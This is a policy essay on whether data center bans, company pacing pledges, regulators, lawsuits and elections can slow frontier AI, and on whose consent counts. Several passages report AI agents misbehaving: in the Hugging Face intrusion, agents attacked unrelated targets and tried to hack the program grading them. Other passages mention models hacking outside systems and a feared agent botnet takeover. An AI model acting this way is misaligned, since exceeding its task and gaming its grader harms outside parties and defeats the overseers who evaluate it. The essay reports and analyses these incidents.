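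Texas also paused large new data centers. In August, Governor Greg Abbott stopped approvals to power them up, and on September 21 he told the state's environmental regulator to issue no permits for them until other agencies had finished their reviews. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, predicted that he would lift the pause straight after the election. Abbott lost to her on November 3, and the regulator was issuing permits again by November 16, after an eight-week freeze, according to *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026).

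### How much have opponents stopped?

Several organizations count projects that face opposition, but they use different criteria. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* includes projects that opponents only delayed, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* gives the same tracker's figures for the next quarter. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts only cancellations, as does Relae, whose figures appear in McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

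| Source | Period in 2026 | What it counted | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch, in TechSpot | April–June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae, in McLaren | July–September | Canceled | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap | July–September | Canceled | Not given | About $130 billion |
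| Heatmap | January–September | Canceled | Not given | At least $260 billion |

Heatmap's total for the third quarter is twice Relae's, and Heatmap thinks its figure is too low because only about 60% of projects disclose planned investment. The $260 billion is nearly a third of the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expected to spend on data centers and AI in 2026. That ratio overstates the share of spending lost, because developers would have spent the $260 billion over several years and they always propose more than they build.

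Gigawatts are a better basis for comparison. Opponents helped stop 25 American projects in 2025, with a combined demand of at least 4.7 gigawatts, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). S&P Global expected American data centers to draw 82.3 gigawatts in 2026, about 18 gigawatts (28%) more than the year before. The projects canceled in 2025 would therefore have used about a quarter of one year's growth. The canceled capacity is probably much higher for 2026.

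The bans themselves have stopped very little construction. According to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, they were delaying 2.3 gigawatts of capacity, while developers expected to bring 38 gigawatts online in 2027. Many places passed a ban before anyone wanted to build there. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium without having received a proposal, and Independence County, Arkansas, adopted one that lasts through 2031, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026*. Of the 16 projects on Relae's list, zoning bans killed four, local governments formally rejected seven, and developers withdrew the other five.

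Brookings expects that moratoria will not slow projects already under way. Moratoria work best against early-stage projects, as refusals of mines and gas wells did.

### Ways around a refusal

Fortune (2026) reported that construction of a $16 billion data center in Saline, Michigan, began only weeks after a vote against it. Gradient Flow, a technology newsletter, describes what appears to be the same dispute. A township voted 4 to 1 against rezoning the land, the developer sued, and the township settled because it couldn't afford to keep fighting a much richer opponent. The settlement included money for schools and public services, but residents could no longer refuse the project.

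A developer can also look for land that the local council doesn't control. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that residents of Ypsilanti Township, also in Michigan, have been fighting a data center that the state's largest university wants to build with Los Alamos National Laboratory. A township's zoning may not apply to a public university. The US Department of Energy has also offered AI developers land at four of its sites, in Idaho, Kentucky, South Carolina and Tennessee, and counties have little power over federal land.

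A state could go further and preempt local bans on data centers with a law like the one that ended Denton's fracking ban. After the 2026 elections, that looks unlikely in several of the states that matter most, because the incoming governors of Texas, Georgia and Maine have all called for pauses of their own. It would be easier for Congress to override all the states at once, but Democrats who campaigned against data centers are about to take control of it.

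### Are people voting against AI or against the noise?

Most objections concern what a data center would do to the neighborhood. An early report, Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, listed higher utility bills, water use, noise, falling property values and the loss of green space. The share of Americans who thought data centers were mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% to 54% between January and the summer of 2026, according to Pew figures in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026).

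A woman who votes against a data center because she expects a bigger electricity bill might vote for it if the developer paid for the new power lines. She may have no opinion about the speed of AI, so her vote should not be counted as support for a slowdown.

However, the official reasons for moratoria are a poor guide to what people think of AI. *Tracking the Bipartisan Punching Bag* tracked 37 active moratoria and found that the most common stated reason was zoning, followed by community opposition and effects on water and energy. A town council has power over land use but not over AI, so its lawyers will cite zoning regardless of what residents care about.

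Some people seem to be objecting to the pace of AI development. In *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, Betz (2026) reports that voters' concerns included the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure, electricity costs and local control. Gradient Flow puts opposition to data centers at close to 70%, even among people with no project nearby, and suspects that the buildings have become a proxy for whether AI should develop this quickly. In an NBC exit poll that Stanciuc cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Because the poll combined the two, it doesn't show how many of those voters were concerned about AI itself rather than local issues such as their water supply.

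*Where the compute goes when the moratorium lands (part 1)*, published by the cooling equipment maker Iceotope, points out that communities reject projects even when the plans include recycled cooling water and caps on water use. Residents might do this because water was never their real objection, or because they don't believe the developer. Gradient Flow reports that "I don't believe them" is a common response to such promises.

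A pollster could separate these motives by telling half of a sample that a proposed data center would train AI models and the other half that it would store hospital records. If both halves were equally opposed, the objection would be to the building. The November votes are strong evidence that people don't want data centers near them, but until someone runs this test, they are weak evidence of how fast people want AI to advance. The national polls with direct questions about pace are a better source.

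### Where the refused computers go

A developer that loses one site can look for another. Iceotope, which can sell its equipment wherever the computers go, says "The capital doesn't disappear, it relocates." Gradient Flow suggests the computers might go to Texas, Tennessee, the Dakotas or abroad. The published totals count cancellations but don't follow developers to their next site, so they can't show how much of the refused capacity moved elsewhere.

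Earlier limits on data centers in other countries give some idea of whether refusing them slows AI. Governments and grid operators imposed those limits because land or power was short, not because residents had voted, but a developer faces the same choice either way.

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and cautiously resumed in 2022. Developers instead built in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait. Johor had few data centers before then and became one of the largest markets in Southeast Asia. Cheap land and power would have attracted some developers anyway, but this is still an unusually clear case of displacement, because a data center in Johor can serve customers in Singapore almost as well as one in the city.

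Amsterdam and a neighboring municipality paused new data centers in 2019 and allowed them again a year later, within limits. In 2022 the Dutch government barred the largest ones from most of the country but made exceptions for two places in the north, so in effect it planned where they would go instead.

The grid operator largely stopped offering new connections to data centers in Dublin around 2022. Data centers still increased their share of Ireland's metered electricity from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, because those with existing contracts kept expanding. A limit on new projects can take years to affect total electricity use.

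Developers have more trouble moving data centers elsewhere when many places refuse at once. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45% of planned American capacity. Some towns are also trying to avoid becoming the next choice. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota. The European supermarkets' joint refusal of GM food was strong for the same reason, but the supermarkets had to sell food in Europe. An American developer can run its models in another country, perhaps one where residents have no say. For now, a town's vote doesn't meet the fourth condition of consent, that refusal changes the pace.

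### Power, chips and money

Many data centers would be late even without opposition. Sightline Climate reported in February that as many as half of the projects due to open worldwide in 2026 could face delays, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Sightline attributed the risk to power constraints and shortages of grid equipment as well as local opposition.

In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that data centers would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. The agency expected slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment to limit that growth. Planned projects in Texas and Northern Virginia would need far more power than the local grids can support, so developers will never build some of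 them.

Refusing a data center may have no effect when something else, such as grid capacity or chip supply, is the bottleneck. Suppose a grid can connect 10 new data centers by 2028 and developers have proposed 15. If residents refuse three, the grid can still connect 10 of the remaining 12. The number built falls only if residents refuse more than five. New York may be in this position, since it had more than 12 gigawatts of large projects waiting for a connection when the governor ordered her pause. A chip shortage can have the same effect, because a manufacturer that has sold out can send a canceled site's chips to the next customer.

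Investors also have doubts about data centers. AI stocks crashed in the week of the midterms, and President Trump blamed the Democrats' victory. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, reply that these stocks had been falling for weeks. They cite an estimate from the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. That gap would frighten lenders even if there were no local opposition to data centers.

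The causes of cancellation also overlap. A lender is more likely to withdraw from a project that a local vote could stop, and a developer who is short of money has less reason to fight a hostile council. Counts of cancellations therefore probably overstate the effect of opposition alone.

### What if opposition did reduce the total?

If refusals did reduce the world's computing power, the delay to AI would depend on how much of AI's progress comes from computing power and how much from better algorithms, which achieve the same performance with fewer chips.

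In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide was growing 2.5-fold a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated the gains from algorithms at about sixfold a year. At these rates, "effective computing", the product of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, grows 2.5 × 6 = 15-fold a year and rises a thousandfold in ln 1000 ÷ ln 15, or about 2.55 years. The table shows what happens if computing power grows more slowly while algorithms keep improving sixfold a year.

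| Yearly growth in computing | Yearly growth in effective computing | Time to a thousandfold rise | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 15-fold | 2.55 years | None |
| 2.41-fold | 14.5-fold | 2.59 years | About two weeks |
| 2-fold | 12-fold | 2.78 years | Under three months |
| No growth | 6-fold | 3.86 years | About 16 months |

The second row shows roughly what the existing bans might achieve. They were holding up 2.3 gigawatts, which is 6% of the 38 gigawatts due in 2027. Growing 2.5-fold a year means adding 1.5 times the existing amount each year. Permanently losing 6% of every addition would reduce that to 1.41 times.

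Slowing growth to twofold would take far more opposition than this. By the end of the 2.78 years, the world would have about 54% of the AI computing it would otherwise have had, but the thousandfold rise would be delayed by less than three months.

This simplified calculation assumes that both rates stay constant and that global chip sales are a fair guide to what one leading company can use. A thousandfold rise in effective computing also doesn't make a model a thousand times as capable. The most important assumption is that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate with fewer chips, but researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need computing.

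In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years, which fits the calculation. But he also called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which suggests that the calculation understates the delay. If computing grew only twofold a year and the lack of experiments cut algorithmic progress from sixfold to fourfold a year, a thousandfold rise would take about 3.3 years. The delay would then be about nine months instead of three. Nobody knows how strongly algorithmic progress depends on computing, so the real delay could be longer or shorter.

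### Who would go short of computing?

A company that has fewer chips than it planned for can choose what to cut. Suppose it expected a million chips and meant to use 300,000 to develop its next model and 700,000 to serve customers. If canceled data centers left it with 800,000, it could keep 300,000 on the new model and cut the number serving customers by 29%, to 500,000. The model would arrive on time, but fewer people could use it, or they would pay more. The company couldn't cut service too far, because customers' payments help fund the next model.

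Scarcity would also affect some customers much more than others. Gradient Flow expects banks, technology companies and governments to outbid startups and individuals for the most capable systems. A large bank might hardly notice the shortage, while a two-person design firm might have to use an older model.

Refusing data centers is therefore more likely to slow the spread of AI than to delay the best models. That would still help people who worry about how quickly AI is entering schools and offices. It would do much less for those who fear what the most powerful models could do, since a single company with enough chips could still build one.

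## Who can slow the release of AI models today, and do they answer to the public?

A developer can release a new AI model without approval from any US agency. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of the biggest AI companies said they wanted to slow development, and President Trump refused to help. Many proposals followed, but outsiders can enforce very few of them.

### From rogue agents to a White House accord

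In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing far faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an intrusion at Hugging Face that summer in which, according to Amodei, OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

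The essay proposed three steps:

1. Frontier AI companies give embedded outside evaluators, such as METR, the same sort of access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This would need government support, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. (Competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law.)
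3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei added that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and that a slower pace would leave time for public deliberation. But under the three steps, evaluators, companies and governments would do the work, and the public would have no power to decide when the time for deliberation ended.

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, posted "Dario is right", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company was considering slowing down (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Trump rejected a slowdown within two days, saying that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" (MPR News, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI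 slowdown*). His main concern was competition with China (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page pact calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Amodei called it only "a start". The accord mentions possible future laws, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

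### A speed limit for training

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more technical proposal on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He wanted developers to compare their models by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Each developer would promise not to cross "common limits," based on loss and other measures, until it could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

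Researchers calculate the loss from the probability the model gave to each fragment of text that actually came next. They take the natural logarithm of each probability, reverse the sign and average the results. If a model always gives the right fragment a probability of one quarter, its loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. A better model that always gives it a probability of one half has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Perplexity expresses the same thing as a number of equally likely choices, which is four for the first model and two for the second.

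OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year since then. A fall of 0.05 would have taken more than two years at the old rate but takes about four months at the new one. Developers could therefore reach a limit much sooner than the older trend suggests. The sample was small, however, and the blogger thezvi (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord worried the sudden change might be a measurement artifact.

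Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 that loss has three weaknesses as a limit. The most serious is that it does not account for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets feedback after pretraining. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models. The capability score combines results from many tests.

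| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A rule against training any model to a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) reports Kaplan's second objection, that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. The third was that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misbehavior. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some of the recent incidents.

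Kaplan would also track a model's capability once all its training is done, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026) likewise argued in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that monitoring and the share of development work done by AI deserve at least as much attention as performance. These measures would be harder to cheat than loss alone, but also harder for outsiders to check.

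Both proposals are about the pace of development, so a company could stay within any training limit and still release finished models as quickly as it liked. Setting a limit also requires judging how much risk is acceptable, and a chief scientist's expertise in measuring loss doesn't give him a special right to make that judgment for everyone else.

### What the promises are worth

On November 30, between the two scientists' posts, Amodei asked Congress for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The essay set out five principles, which Stanton (2026) summarized in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*:

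- Companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models, and the government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. A much stronger model might have to wait for a set period before helping to build its successors.
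- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The second principle would let the US government stop a particular release, which it has no power to do now. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the reaction outside Anthropic was chilly.

Anthropic has begun to follow some of these principles voluntarily. It now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research to improve future ones, and it postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. The 14-day wait is modest. If a company trained a new model every 90 days, the wait would lengthen each cycle by at most 16%, and probably by less, because researchers could keep using the older model.

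None of the pacing steps taken between September and early December legally binds the whole industry. The accord relies on its signatories to comply voluntarily, the limits on loss are still a proposal, and Anthropic can end its waiting period at any time. A public promise may still have some legal force, because US law prohibits companies from deceiving their customers. If a company advertised a waiting period and secretly skipped it, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, might have a case. But the company could avoid that by announcing that it had changed its policy.

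### Who has legal power over a release?

Legislatures, regulators and courts could all slow a release, but most would need a new law or a successful case first.

| Body | Power over a release | Use by early December 2026 | How the public reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Can delay or withhold any model immediately | Anthropic withheld one model, and OpenAI delayed parts of another | As customers, recruits or critics |
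| Congress | Can pass a law, but needs two thirds of each chamber to override a veto | No general power to block releases created | Elections every two years |
| California | Can require disclosure and fine companies | Has a disclosure law for frontier models | State elections and ballot initiatives |
| FTC | Can pursue unfair or deceptive practices | Subpoenas and demands for testimony | Complaints, and elections for those who appoint its members |
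| US courts | Can order a company to stop | No halt to frontier development | Lawsuits by people whom the law allows to sue |
| European Commission | Can restrict a model's access to the EU market | Questions, with formal investigations reportedly planned | The European Parliament and national governments |

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their Senate leader, said AI would be a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything Congress passed. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might cooperate after seeing the consequences of doing nothing. Congress could also attach AI rules to a budget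 or defense bill the president wants to sign.

States can act without the president. California's law on frontier models requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects staff who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. Officials can fine a company that breaks these rules, but the law doesn't let them block a release. Californians can also pass laws through ballot initiatives, and several leading developers are based in their state. An initiative that required a waiting period before each release would come closer to public consent than anything now in force, although voters in one state would be deciding for everybody else.

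The federal government could remove that power, as Texas did with Denton's. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* describes a White House proposal to preempt state AI laws without creating a new regulatory body. Congress would have to enact it, and that looks less likely now that Democrats are taking over.

The FTC can already act against unfair and deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The agency has blocked the use of an AI system before. Under a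 2023 settlement, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to stop using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, but that system had already wrongly flagged people as shoplifters. The FTC would find it harder to show that a model no one has used yet is unfair to consumers.

A court could stop several developers with one order. On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They sued under California's laws against unfair business practices and cited company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

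In 2004, California's voters passed a ballot measure that requires private parties suing under the state's main unfair competition law to show that they lost money or property. This is difficult for the plaintiffs, whose complaint is about a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The suit gives the public a way to seek a halt that doesn't depend on the president, but a judge has to apply the law whether or not most people want one.

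The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has the most direct legal power to slow a release. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, and losing access to EU customers could cost it far more.

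By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts testing because it counts as research. If they are right, the Commission has power over the models a company sells but not over the experiments that led to the summer's incidents.

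Europeans have only indirect influence over the Commission. National governments nominate its members, and the elected European Parliament approves them and can dismiss the whole Commission. A nurse in Lisbon who wants a model delayed can vote for a party that agrees with her, but not directly on the delay. A nurse in Ohio has even less influence over the Commission, and a European restriction wouldn't stop the developer from selling the model in her state.

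### Staff, customers and investors

AI companies depend on people who can leave or withhold their money. Amodei claims that recruits are especially influential. Amodei asks candidates who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Amodei writes that after a few do, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. This is plausible, because there are few top researchers and every company wants them. But Amodei is a chief executive explaining why the company's own strategy works, and gives no figures.

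The evidence on whether existing staff can slow releases is mixed. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic days before Amodei's September essay and publicly accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The timing suggests that the resignation may have added to the pressure, though Amodei didn't give it as a reason. Basu describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

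Staff can also push a company to move faster. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days. Many of them owned shares that would have lost value if the company had collapsed.

Investors have similar reasons to dislike delay. In its leaked prospectus for a public share sale, Anthropic set out a path to a value above $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he thought public shareholders might make caution harder. But OpenAI was reportedly also trying to raise at least $30 billion from private investors, who also want a return.

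Customers could refuse to buy, but forcing a developer to wait would take a few large buyers acting together, as with the supermarkets and GM soya. Staff and investors also don't represent the public. A researcher with a rare skill may be able to change a company's policy, while a translator who loses work to the company's product can do little more than cancel her subscription.

### Should companies set their own pace?

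In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) says he thinks AI companies shouldn't set the pace. He accepts that the concern expressed by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, is probably genuine, but says it comes second to commercial ambition. Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and it didn't postpone its share sale. Karpf argues that Anthropic's proposals would all benefit the company, partly because they would make rivals adopt practices it already follows, and he expects it to revise the proposals if they get in its way.

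Karpf is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit those supervisors because the government requires it. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who does similar work alongside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and may hesitate to upset a future employer. If the company's investors pay the evaluator a matching salary instead, the evaluator is no longer independent of them. Karpf cites as a warning Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

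The arrangement that Anthropic announced in October answers part of this objection. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that six METR staff got employee-like access, and that the company can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them. But METR still can't order Anthropic to delay a model, and it has access only with the company's permission.

The best reply to Karpf is that only the companies can act immediately. OpenAI could pause part of its training that summer without waiting for a hearing. The new Congress doesn't meet until January, and a lawsuit can take years. If the danger is as close as Amodei believes, a rule that takes effect in 2028 may be too late.

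Karpf's description of Amodei as trusting the industry to regulate itself also looks less accurate since the November essay, in which Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that defects can put the public at risk. He now wants the government to be able to block Anthropic's own models. But the suspicion that Anthropic wants rules that suit it still stands, since it already has embedded evaluators and a waiting period.

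The need for speed justifies letting a company stop a training run by itself, but not letting it decide alone when to restart. In August, OpenAI made both decisions about its largest training run. An outside body could have reviewed the restart during the pause without delaying the emergency response. That body would also have needed the power to block the restart, which neither METR nor any US agency had.

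### Did public opinion move any of these decisions?

The companies mostly attribute their decisions to incidents and to the growing power of the models. OpenAI paused because of evidence about hacking, and Amodei's September essay cited faster progress and the Hugging Face intrusion. About the same share of Americans thought AI was moving too fast in May as in October, so a change in public opinion can't explain why the companies changed course in between.

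Public opinion could still have influenced the accord indirectly. At the signing, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke of the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine. A company that expects voters to demand regulation has a reason to look careful beforehand. In that case, public anger would have helped produce the accord's promises about safety controls, but those controls don't set the pace of releases.

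Trump's response is better evidence that a president can ignore majority opinion. Most Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, but he rejected a slowdown because of rivalry with China. Two weeks later he did bring the companies together, which Basu presents as a response to a series of safety failures. The accord let him address those failures without slowing the companies down.

The midterm elections changed who controls Congress, but they are hard to read as a vote on the pace of AI. Candidates in both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) by the law firm WilmerHale. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concluded that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. A voter who switched parties because of her electricity bill may have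 unintentionally helped elect a Congress that regulates AI.

AI money also paid for campaigning on both sides. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million and opposed strict state rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. Transformer found that the industry's groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well. This suggests that campaign spending couldn't persuade voters to support light regulation, but the Democrats' wide victory would have defeated many candidates regardless of their views on AI.

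So far, the elections have most clearly affected politicians' plans. Parthasarathy thinks that voters sent a message that they are unhappy about AI, and that Democrats are taking it seriously. Schumer's office was promising comprehensive legislation within weeks. Voters therefore have some influence, but a promise to legislate is still several steps from delaying a model's release.

Voters can influence data center projects when an elected official already has the power they want used. Campaign pressure probably explains Governor Abbott's pause on data centers in Texas, and its end soon after his defeat, better than any change in the evidence. If a governor or president had to sign a permit for each frontier model, voters could apply the same pressure to a release.

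## Whose consent would count when everyone is affected?

A U.S. president who had to sign a permit for each frontier model would answer only to voters in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. People in Lagos and Jakarta use the same models, and criminals could use them to attack a hospital in either city. Somebody can list a mine's neighbors and ask for their consent, but the list for frontier AI would include everyone alive, and arguably people who haven't been born yet.

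### The all-affected principle

The all-affected principle is the idea that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray trace it to the Roman emperor Justinian's law code, which held that what touches all must be approved by all. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave it a modern form in 1970, stating that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government.

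Dahl thought that giving a say to everyone affected by a decision was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he saw its awkward consequences. People who pay more tax are more affected by tax policy, so they might claim more votes. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to them.

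The philosopher Robert Goodin argued seriously for much the same conclusion in 2007. Suppose a town asks only its own residents whether to dam a river. Leaving out the farmers downstream harms them only if the residents vote yes, because the dam would then take their water. But the town can't know the result before deciding who can vote, so it has to include everyone whom any possible result might affect. Goodin concluded that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them.

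A narrower principle would give a say only to people who have to obey the government making the decision. A Kenyan would have no claim to vote on American AI law, since it doesn't bind her. But companies make most decisions about releasing AI, and those decisions affect her even though the companies don't govern her. Dahl's wording of the all-affected principle covers only governments, though Fung and Gray note that many later writers apply it to companies too.

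People who already have a vote tend to resist sharing it. Goodin points out in a chapter of *Empowering Affected Interests* (2024) that each new voter weakens the existing votes, which helps explain the resistance to electoral reform in 19th-century Britain. In a worldwide vote on AI, an American's ballot would count for about a 24th as much as in a national vote.

Some versions of the principle give people influence in proportion to how much a decision affects them. Parents, for example, already have more say in a school than other local residents do. But people disagree about what effects AI will have. A translator deserves more say than a gardener if the main danger is unemployment, but an equal say if it is a system that escapes human control, since both are equally exposed to that. So nobody could set the weights without first settling the dispute that the vote is supposed to be about.

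Future people can't vote. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö argues that this doesn't breach the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, because we cannot affect people who live several generations after us. A well-known argument supports a similar conclusion. Big changes alter who meets whom, and therefore who is born. A woman born in 2200 might never have existed if AI had arrived more slowly, so it is hard for her to complain that its speed made her worse off.

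Many philosophers treat that argument as a puzzle rather than as permission to ignore the future. Tännsjö also excludes from it our close descendants, whom we already care about in the ordinary way. A child born in 2030 will live with today's decisions about AI for longer than most of today's voters will. Her parents can speak for her, but she won't have consented to those decisions.

### Free, prior and informed consent

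Indigenous peoples have the best-developed claim to give or refuse consent as a group. In 2007 the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples called on states to obtain their free, prior and informed consent to projects that affect their lands. "Free" means without coercion, "prior" means before the project goes ahead, and "informed" means people know what it involves. *'Free prior and informed consent', social complexity and the mining industry* (Owen and Kemp, 2014) traces the claim to the Indigenous movement's demand for self-determination.

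This kind of consent can work because the group exists before the project does. When the Saugeen Ojibway Nation voted on burying nuclear waste near Lake Huron, it already had members, a territory and a way of making decisions, so Ontario Power Generation knew whom to ask and what would count as an answer.

Even with a defined group, Owen and Kemp found no universally accepted definition of the consent process and no clarity about what counts as consent. They also warned that in a repressive country, people who speak against a mine during the process may suffer for it afterwards. A worldwide vote on AI would have the same problem wherever it is risky to contradict the government.

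Some mining companies have shown interest in extending the consent process to communities that aren't Indigenous. It could also suit certain uses of AI. Parents could decide whether their children's school adopts an AI tutor, and nurses could decide whether their ward uses software that monitors their work. Each group has a known membership and a specific proposal it can refuse. But a thousand schools could turn down the tutor without delaying the next model, and humanity has no body that could refuse on everyone's behalf.

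### One objector or a bare majority

Justinian's rule, read literally, requires unanimity. If one person in a million worldwide objected to a new model, about 8,000 people could each stop it. Unanimity protects everyone from imposed risks, but it would probably rule out every new technology.

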